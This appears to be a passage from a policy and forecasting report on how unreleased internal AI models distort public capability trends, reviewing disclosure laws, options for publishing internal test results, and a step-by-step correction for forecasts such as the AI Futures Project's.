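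Using test dates instead of release dates cannot correct for models that are never released. If a company develops a new model every two months but never releases one of them, the public frontier stays flat for four months instead of two. If the government tests every model 11 days before its release, a chart of test dates shows the same four-month flat period, 11 days earlier. A release-based testing programme therefore provides less information about the true frontier as companies hold back more models.

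One solution is to require a report when internal use begins. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies prepare a system card before deploying a highly capable model internally, and share the model's capabilities and evaluation results with selected government agencies. If officials received the report on the day internal use began, they would learn about the model without delay, and $w$ would equal $L$. Regular assessments at fixed dates, like those METR proposes, would also include models with no planned release, but a new model could wait months for the next assessment.

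### What the law requires

Several laws already deal with internal models, but mostly through risk summaries. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's rules and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026.

| Law or proposal | What a developer reports about internal models | Who receives it | Capability scores for internal models |
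|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Not required |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A general safety and security framework; a detailed report only when a model goes on the market | The European Commission's AI Office | Not required before the model goes on the market |
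| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (not passed) | Code, data and model weights if officials ask for them | The Energy Department | Possible on request, but with no enforcement for purely internal models |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act explicitly cover internal use. The summaries they require are confidential and do not have to include the underlying evaluation data, so a summary might conclude that the risk from an internal model is low without giving any benchmark scores. Neither law provides an independent way to check the summaries. Some terms that trigger these duties, such as "extensively", are undefined, so developers have some freedom to decide which internal uses count.

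The RAISE Act also requires developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. SB 53 has no register, though it protects some employees who report problems. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to know which internal models to investigate, but often could get it only by investigating.

The EU's AI Act is broader on paper. It applies when a company puts a system into service for its own use, and its research exemption covers only systems made solely for scientific research and development. Internal models at an AI company may therefore be within its scope. But the detailed Model Report, the document most likely to contain useful scores, is due only when a model goes on the market. Developers must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but they largely decide what counts as material.

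Reports of safety incidents may be better evidence of unreleased models than the regular summaries. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours, while the EU's reporting duty applies throughout a model's life. If an internal model causes an incident, as one of OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face attack, a dated report proves that the model existed by then. Such reports don't establish a model's general capabilities, and models that cause no incidents never appear in them.

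None of the federal proposals from this period would create a public series of internal scores. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let officials ask for a model's weights, but the government could enforce its rules only once a company released the system. Transformer described two other proposals in July. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee had marked up in June, would give CAISI a basis in law and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor, but nobody had introduced it and it was unlikely to advance in that Congress. Either could improve testing without requiring CAISI to publish anything.

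### An index that names no company

A government body with test results for several companies' internal models could publish a combined score. The five developers with CAISI agreements are enough for an average, but too few to hide each company's result reliably. Suppose their best internal models average 168 ECI points. One company then leaves, and the average of the other four is 167. If their scores have not changed, anyone can calculate the missing score:

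$$5 \times 168 - 4 \times 167 = 172$$

A company that stays in the programme can also subtract its own score to work out its rivals' average. Statistical offices have a similar problem, and they often withhold a figure when too few firms contribute to it.

An average also doesn't measure the frontier, which depends on the single best model. The maximum does, but publishing it would reveal one company's exact score, and the leader's closest rival could probably guess whose it was. The maximum is also easier to manipulate. If the leader submits a model 5 points weaker than its best, the average of five companies falls by 1 point, while the maximum can fall by as much as 5.

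The safest version would publish only the average change since the previous round, for companies that took part in both. This would help measure slope bias without revealing any company's level. A company could still exaggerate its progress by submitting a weak model in one round and its best in the next, so evaluators would need to check which models staff were using.

### Publishing after a delay

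Another option is to publish exact results later, for example when the public gets a stronger model or after six months, whichever comes first. By then, a benchmark score is of little use to a rival. The date of first internal use, which forecasters need most, would be more sensitive because it shows how quickly a company turns research into products. A delay doesn't rely on hiding which company had the model, so the small number of developers is less of a problem than it is for an index.

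Delayed publication also makes some ways of gaming the test riskier. If the evaluator records a score at the time of the test, the company cannot revise it after seeing what its rivals release. A company that submitted a weak checkpoint could be embarrassed when outsiders compare the published score with its later claims about what the model had done. But a company could still keep a model out of the test.

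Test results published after a six-month delay give no useful early warning. The simulations by Ho and colleagues needed two to three months of data to detect a doubling in pace, so with the delay, outsiders would recognise one after eight or nine months. That is later than with ordinary public scores and a 90-day release lag. Delayed results are therefore best for checking past estimates of the capability gap, not for detecting a new acceleration.

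### Publishing a range for the lead

A government body could instead publish a broad range for how far the best internal model leads the best public one: less than 2 ECI points, 2 to 5, 5 to 10, or more than 10. This would protect secrets well because it reveals neither the leading company nor its score. The lags known from 2026 imply a gap of about 1.6 to 4.1 points, so a range of 2 to 5 would mostly confirm what forecasters already think. A range of 5 to 10 would be far more informative because it would mean the public frontier was at least four months behind.

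Companies would have a reason to stay below a boundary. If the lead is 5.2 points, the developer may argue for a different setting or task selection that lowers it to 4.9. The evaluator should therefore choose the tests, calculate the lead, and report when measurement error makes two ranges plausible. With so few developers, rivals might still guess which one was responsible for a sudden jump, especially soon after one company finished a large training run. Publishing on fixed quarterly dates would make guessing harder.

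The calculation also needs a body that both governments and companies trust with the details. The closest existing proposal is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which criticises the executive order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The proposal covers checking the classified benchmark rather than publishing from it, but the same assessors could check a range without revealing the scores behind it. Adding an assessor would require more money and take up time in an access window of only 30 days.

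Of these designs, publishing a quarterly range and then exact figures after a delay looks the most practical. Outsiders could spot an unusually large gap from the range, then use the later figures to check whether the ranges had been accurate. SB 53, as signed, sets a modest precedent for publishing information from confidential reports. It requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised, aggregated information about safety incidents every year from 2027, but does not require the same for capability scores.

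AISI is probably the better first publisher, because it already releases results for models the public cannot use. But it depends on developers' cooperation and could lose access to their models if they objected. CAISI would need White House permission to publish a range, so a fixed schedule would be especially important there. If officials blocked a scheduled figure, forecasters would at least know it was missing.

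## Correcting a forecast for models that outsiders cannot test

A forecast of when AI will reach a capability threshold usually starts from a public series such as METR's time horizons or Epoch AI's ECI. The forecaster takes the best score so far, picks a growth rate and calculates when the trend will cross the threshold. Unreleased models bias both the score and the growth rate. They also make the question ambiguous, because a company may have a model that crosses the threshold months before the public does.

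### Two dates for one threshold

Suppose the best public model has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when AI will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2\frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4$$

At 105 days per doubling, a public model will cross the threshold on day 355. If companies hold each model for 90 days before releasing it, an unreleased model will cross on day 265. A business that wants to know when it can buy such a model needs the later date, while a government worried about what AI companies can do with their own models needs the earlier one.

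| Doubling time | Public model crosses | Any model, 42-day lag | Any model, 90-day lag | Any model, 105-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 days | Day 355 | Day 313 | Day 265 | Day 250 |
| 129 days | Day 436 | Day 394 | Day 346 | Day 331 |
| 188 days | Day 636 | Day 594 | Day 546 | Day 531 |

This forecast depends more on the growth rate than on the lag. Going from the shortest to the longest doubling time adds 281 days, while the range of lags seen in 2026 moves the internal date by only 63 days.

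A recent acceleration inside companies would be a bigger problem than the lag. If the true doubling time had halved 90 days ago, to 52.5 days, the public series would not show it yet. The first internal model would cross the threshold on day 88 and the first public one on day 178, each about half a year earlier than forecast.

Another easy mistake is to subtract the lag when the forecast starts from the score of a model the public cannot use. METR's 16-hour score from May 2026 belongs to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted release. A forecast that starts from that score gives day 355 as the internal date and about day 445 as the public date.

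### The AI Futures Project's forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project forecasts milestones that depend on the strongest models in existence. Its "automated coder", for example, is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach that milestone with a model it never releases. But for most of 2026, the project's main evidence was METR's chart, which shows almost entirely public models.

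In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead called the time-horizon trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting when coding will be automated (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Newly tested models and a revised METR task set had convinced them that horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. His median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

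Either of Kokotajlo's changes could outweigh a correction for unreleased models. On a straight extrapolation, dividing the threshold by three removes 1.6 doublings, which would take more than six months at his new rate. The faster doubling time has an even larger effect. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, roughly 11 doublings short of a 2,000-hour working year, so shortening each doubling by 1.5 months brings the date forward by 16 months. The project's model is more complicated, but a 90-day lag would still have been one of the smaller uncertainties.

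By August, the forecasters were less satisfied with time horizons. Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and experts disagreed strongly about how sharply the trend would bend upwards. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other ways to estimate the date. One uses the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters preferred, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

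In the simplest version of the uplift method, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a constant rate. If uplift is $u_0$ today, the time until it reaches $u_1$ is

$$T = D\,\log_2\frac{u_1-1}{u_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Those estimates imply 4.2 doublings over 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. All three methods produced similar dates. After further adjustments, the three forecasters' medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

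The forecasters had already partly corrected for unreleased models by using Anthropic's staff surveys, which covered Mythos Preview, and by estimating uplift separately for internal and public AI. But they had no direct measurement of how much AI was speeding up overall progress at any company.

METR's central estimate in its November assessment of Anthropic was that the pace of progress had doubled, with AI causing about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. (Applying the 80% on a logarithmic scale gives $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74.) The probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in the August model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

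Before the assessment, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Afterwards, all the forecasters in the update expected it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

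The forecasters reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress gave the second half of 2027, even without further acceleration. Extending staff members' own estimates of uplift gave mid-2028. The earliest date, a median of February 2027, came from keeping only the runs of the old model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. That date deserves the least weight because it depends on the small fraction of runs in which the model behaved most unusually, and it treats METR's uncertain estimate as a precise observation. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates moved later.

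### What public data already showed

Outsiders had good evidence of faster progress months before METR's assessment. In its April report on four capability measures, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It tested each curve by fitting it only to data up to a certain date and comparing its predictions with later scores, mainly those from the next six months.

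Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, best fit the ECI, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. This is strong evidence against forecasting from a single line that starts in 2023.

Several steadily accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the data could not show whether AI progress had moved to a faster constant pace or was still speeding up. The gap between the two forecasts grows with the distance to the threshold. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a model that starts at 16 hours reaches 167 hours on day 314, instead of day 355 at a constant pace. It reaches about eight working years, which is ten doublings from the start, on day 684 instead of day 1,050.

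Epoch AI's result also concerns an earlier change than METR's. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, while METR compared Anthropic's pace after October 2025 with a baseline mostly from the reasoning era. Outsiders could not tell from the first acceleration that a second one was under way.

### Three explanations of the surprise

Any surprise at how much better unreleased models were than public ones explains little of the change in the forecast. A lag of three and a half months, the top of the range for 2026, can move a date by about that much, but Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman researcher moved by at least a year. The August forecast had also allowed for some internal use already.

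Ajeya Cotra's January forecast shows how much a single hidden model can matter over a shorter period. She predicted 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40. After the release of Opus 4.6, she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she now expected more than 100. If she had started from that model's 12 hours instead of the 5 hours on the chart in January, and kept the same growth rate, she would have predicted about 58 hours. The higher starting point accounts for about three fifths of her revision on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from changes in her views about how fast models were improving and the way long tasks work.

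The forecasters may instead have missed an acceleration that public data would have revealed later. If Anthropic's pace changed in October 2025, a 90-day release lag and two to three months for detection would have made the change visible in March or April 2026. Signs did appear around then. In spring 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index, but was roughly on trend when outsiders converted its score to the public ECI.

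Benjamin Todd considered four possible causes: a fluke, an unusually large training run, a general improvement in agentic skills, and AI speeding up research. He found the first two most plausible. Public scores alone could not have shown which cause was responsible, because all four can produce the same score. METR could examine training compute and internal research directly, so its report changed forecasts more than another high score would have.

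The timing of Anthropic's disclosures also mattered. The AI Futures Project published its August forecast two days after Anthropic's Risk Report, whose public version left out the company's central estimate of just below 2. The company's measure may not match the forecasters' exactly, but anyone who had seen the private figure would have found it hard to give a 1.7-fold speed-up less than a 4% chance by November. A lag correction would not have recovered that estimate, which was the most useful hidden fact in this case.

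In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks forecasters should have taken the companies' public statements about their internal pace seriously months earlier. This criticism is partly fair, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both described growing use of AI in research, but the public wording in August made the effect seem smaller than it was.

The forecasting model was probably also flawed. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into steps: more capable AI provides more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Davidson concludes that he underestimated the first step most, because a moderate rise in ECI led to a large rise in useful labour. A forecaster who got that relationship wrong would have been surprised even with exact scores for every internal model. Anyone who doubts that AI provided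 the labour has to explain the faster progress by a change at another step, such as research becoming easier.

Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model's parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusions. A faulty link between capability and research speed seems to explain the most, and the greater strength of unreleased models the least. The faulty link was harder to spot because evidence stayed inside Anthropic.

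### How far to trust the November estimate

The revised forecasts depend heavily on METR's central estimate for one company. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up, measured on a logarithmic scale, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up implies an AI-driven factor between 1.2 and 2.4. METR's estimate of 1.4 across all developers implies a factor of about 1.3. An AI-driven factor of 1.2 would have been close to what the August model predicted. The redactions make it harder for outsiders to choose between these values.

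In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) challenges the attribution, pointing out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation but did not rule out compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute to test their ideas. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI's help. As a rough correction, dividing by 1.24 would reduce a total speed-up of 2 to 1.6 for everything else, and a total of 1.4 to 1.13.

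This objection weakens the case for rapid compounding more than the case that progress is faster now, because a company cannot keep doubling its experiment compute relative to trend, while better AI could keep adding research labour. But if AI's help makes the extra compute worth buying, some of the compute's effect is indirectly due to AI.

Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, which had seemed to fall behind but then released models that nearly matched its rivals'. This would be surprising if AI-driven research were already giving Anthropic and OpenAI a decisive lead. It is only moderate evidence against such a lead, because the gap between internal models may not have closed, and Google may have spent more on compute. Tadepalli's most important caution is that METR studied the automation of AI research, so its report provides little evidence that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly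 lead to the later milestone, AI that beats experts in every other field.

Data from inside companies can also move a forecast later. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a real task inside each company can be before its AI's success rate drops below 80%. For 1 September, an extrapolation that converts ECI scores into METR horizons gave 26.7 hours. Naam calculated that this was 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his central estimate for Google, which puts those estimates at about 12 and 9 minutes.

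Part of the difference comes from comparing the frontier with different models. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Company staff are also presumably faster at their own tasks than METR's contractors, and some of the tasks they gave to AI may have been impossible. Even so, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take about 530 days at the 105-day rate. A forecast that treats 167 hours on METR's tasks as a month of real research work could therefore be wrong by much more than any release lag.

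Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the extrapolations are wrong about the growth rate as well as the level, and no single conversion factor will correct them. Four months of data from one company are not enough to be confident about this.

### Indirect signals

Without scores for internal models, forecasters look for side effects of better AI, such as revenue, which is hard to fake. The AI Futures Project found that the leading company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. But customers mostly pay for models they can use, so revenue mainly reflects the best public models. A company that kept its best model internal could have flat sales while its capabilities rose. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

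Combined revenue can grow faster each year even if each company's growth rate stays the same, because the faster-growing company makes up a rising share of the total. Todd reports that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company grows 3.5-fold and the other tenfold, their combined revenue grows 5.1-fold when the faster company has a quarter of the total and 6.75-fold when it has half.

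The price of computing power could in principle reveal internal use, since a company that gets more value from its own AI should be willing to pay more for chips. Rental prices had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but Todd found that they had risen by 30% in four months. A surge in customers' use of coding agents or a shortage of chips would also raise prices, so prices are better evidence that demand has changed than that internal use caused the change.

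Staff productivity is closer to the question but hard to measure. METR (2026) ran experiments in which open-source developers did tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer. In a later experiment, tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning developers and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true speed-up could be much larger, because the experiment was missing many of the developers and tasks that would have benefited most from AI.

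METR found in May that Anthropic's survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a request that the company publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. The surveys behind the August forecast are also weak evidence of a trend, because the earlier figure of 1.25 was a median for heavy users of Claude Code and the later figure of 4 was a geometric mean from a different survey.

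Asking what researchers would give up may produce more careful answers. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. OpenAI asked a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's compute to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a labour speed-up of about 1.3. But GPT-5.2 was already a strong model in December 2025, so the answer measures only the gain from AI since then.

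A company's code output is easier to count but easy to misread. METR (2026) considered an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, a standard economic formula gives an overall uplift of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. If AI code is twice as long as human code for the same function, the true rise is fourfold and the uplift is 2. Much of the AI code may also be code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

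Measures of how much research AI has automated become most sensitive just when they matter most. If AI does a share $s$ of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, work speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Automating 80% of the work makes it 5 times as fast, and automating 90% makes it 10 times as fast. When the share is high, an error of a few percentage points therefore greatly changes the predicted speed. The formula also assumes the share refers to time, while companies often report shares of tasks or code.

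Agreement between these signals is encouraging only if they are independent. The AI Futures Project was somewhat reassured in August when forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. But the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift model before he set his own parameters. Three months later, the group revised its whole forecast because of one report.

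### A correction procedure

A forecaster can correct a public trend as follows, using the 167-hour threshold as an example.

1. State the target. Here it is the first model anywhere, released or not, with a 50% horizon of 167 hours on METR's kind of tasks. It is not the first model that can do a month of real research, and it assumes that no government or company deliberately slows development.

2. Extend the public trend and keep the result. With a 105-day doubling time, a public model crosses on day 355.

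3. Apply a range of release lags. Lags from six weeks to three and a half months put the internal crossing between days 250 and 313, or at day 265 for a 90-day lag. If a company seems likely to hold its best models indefinitely, the lag should affect only the public date, which could then be much later.

4. Add evidence from inside companies, starting with its growth rate. The safer ratio, METR's 1.4 for all developers, has to multiply the growth rate of the period METR used as its baseline. Horizons doubled about every four months in 2024 and 2025, so a rate 1.4 times as fast means a doubling every 87 days. The public crossing is then day 294 and the internal one, with a 90-day lag, day 204.

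5. Check whether any acceleration counts twice. Multiplying the recent 105-day rate by 1.4 would move both dates another 40 days earlier, because that rate already includes part of the speed-up. The AI Futures Project fixed a related error in August. Its model had assumed that the current pace of progress was what people would have achieved without AI. As AI began to help, the model would have built that help into its starting trend and then added it again, which made the automated coder arrive too soon.

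6. Discount the inside evidence. Giving equal weight to the ordinary trend and the accelerated one puts the internal crossing at about day 235 and the public one at about day 325. Equal weight is a judgement, and a forecaster who trusts METR's redacted evidence more could reasonably choose a higher weight for the accelerated trend. For a threshold several years away, the weight should also depend on how likely AI is to be the cause, because a one-off gain would not compound.

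7. Publish the corrected and uncorrected dates together. In this example, they are day 355 for a public model on the public trend and about day 235 for any model after both corrections, with a range from day 189 to day 313. That range covers only the release lag and the possible acceleration. Errors in the horizon measurements would make it considerably wider.

The two dates also need different tests. METR can settle the uncorrected forecast by measuring a public model. The corrected forecast can stay unresolved for months after the event, so the forecaster should state in advance what evidence would settle it, such as a dated internal evaluation that a company publishes later.
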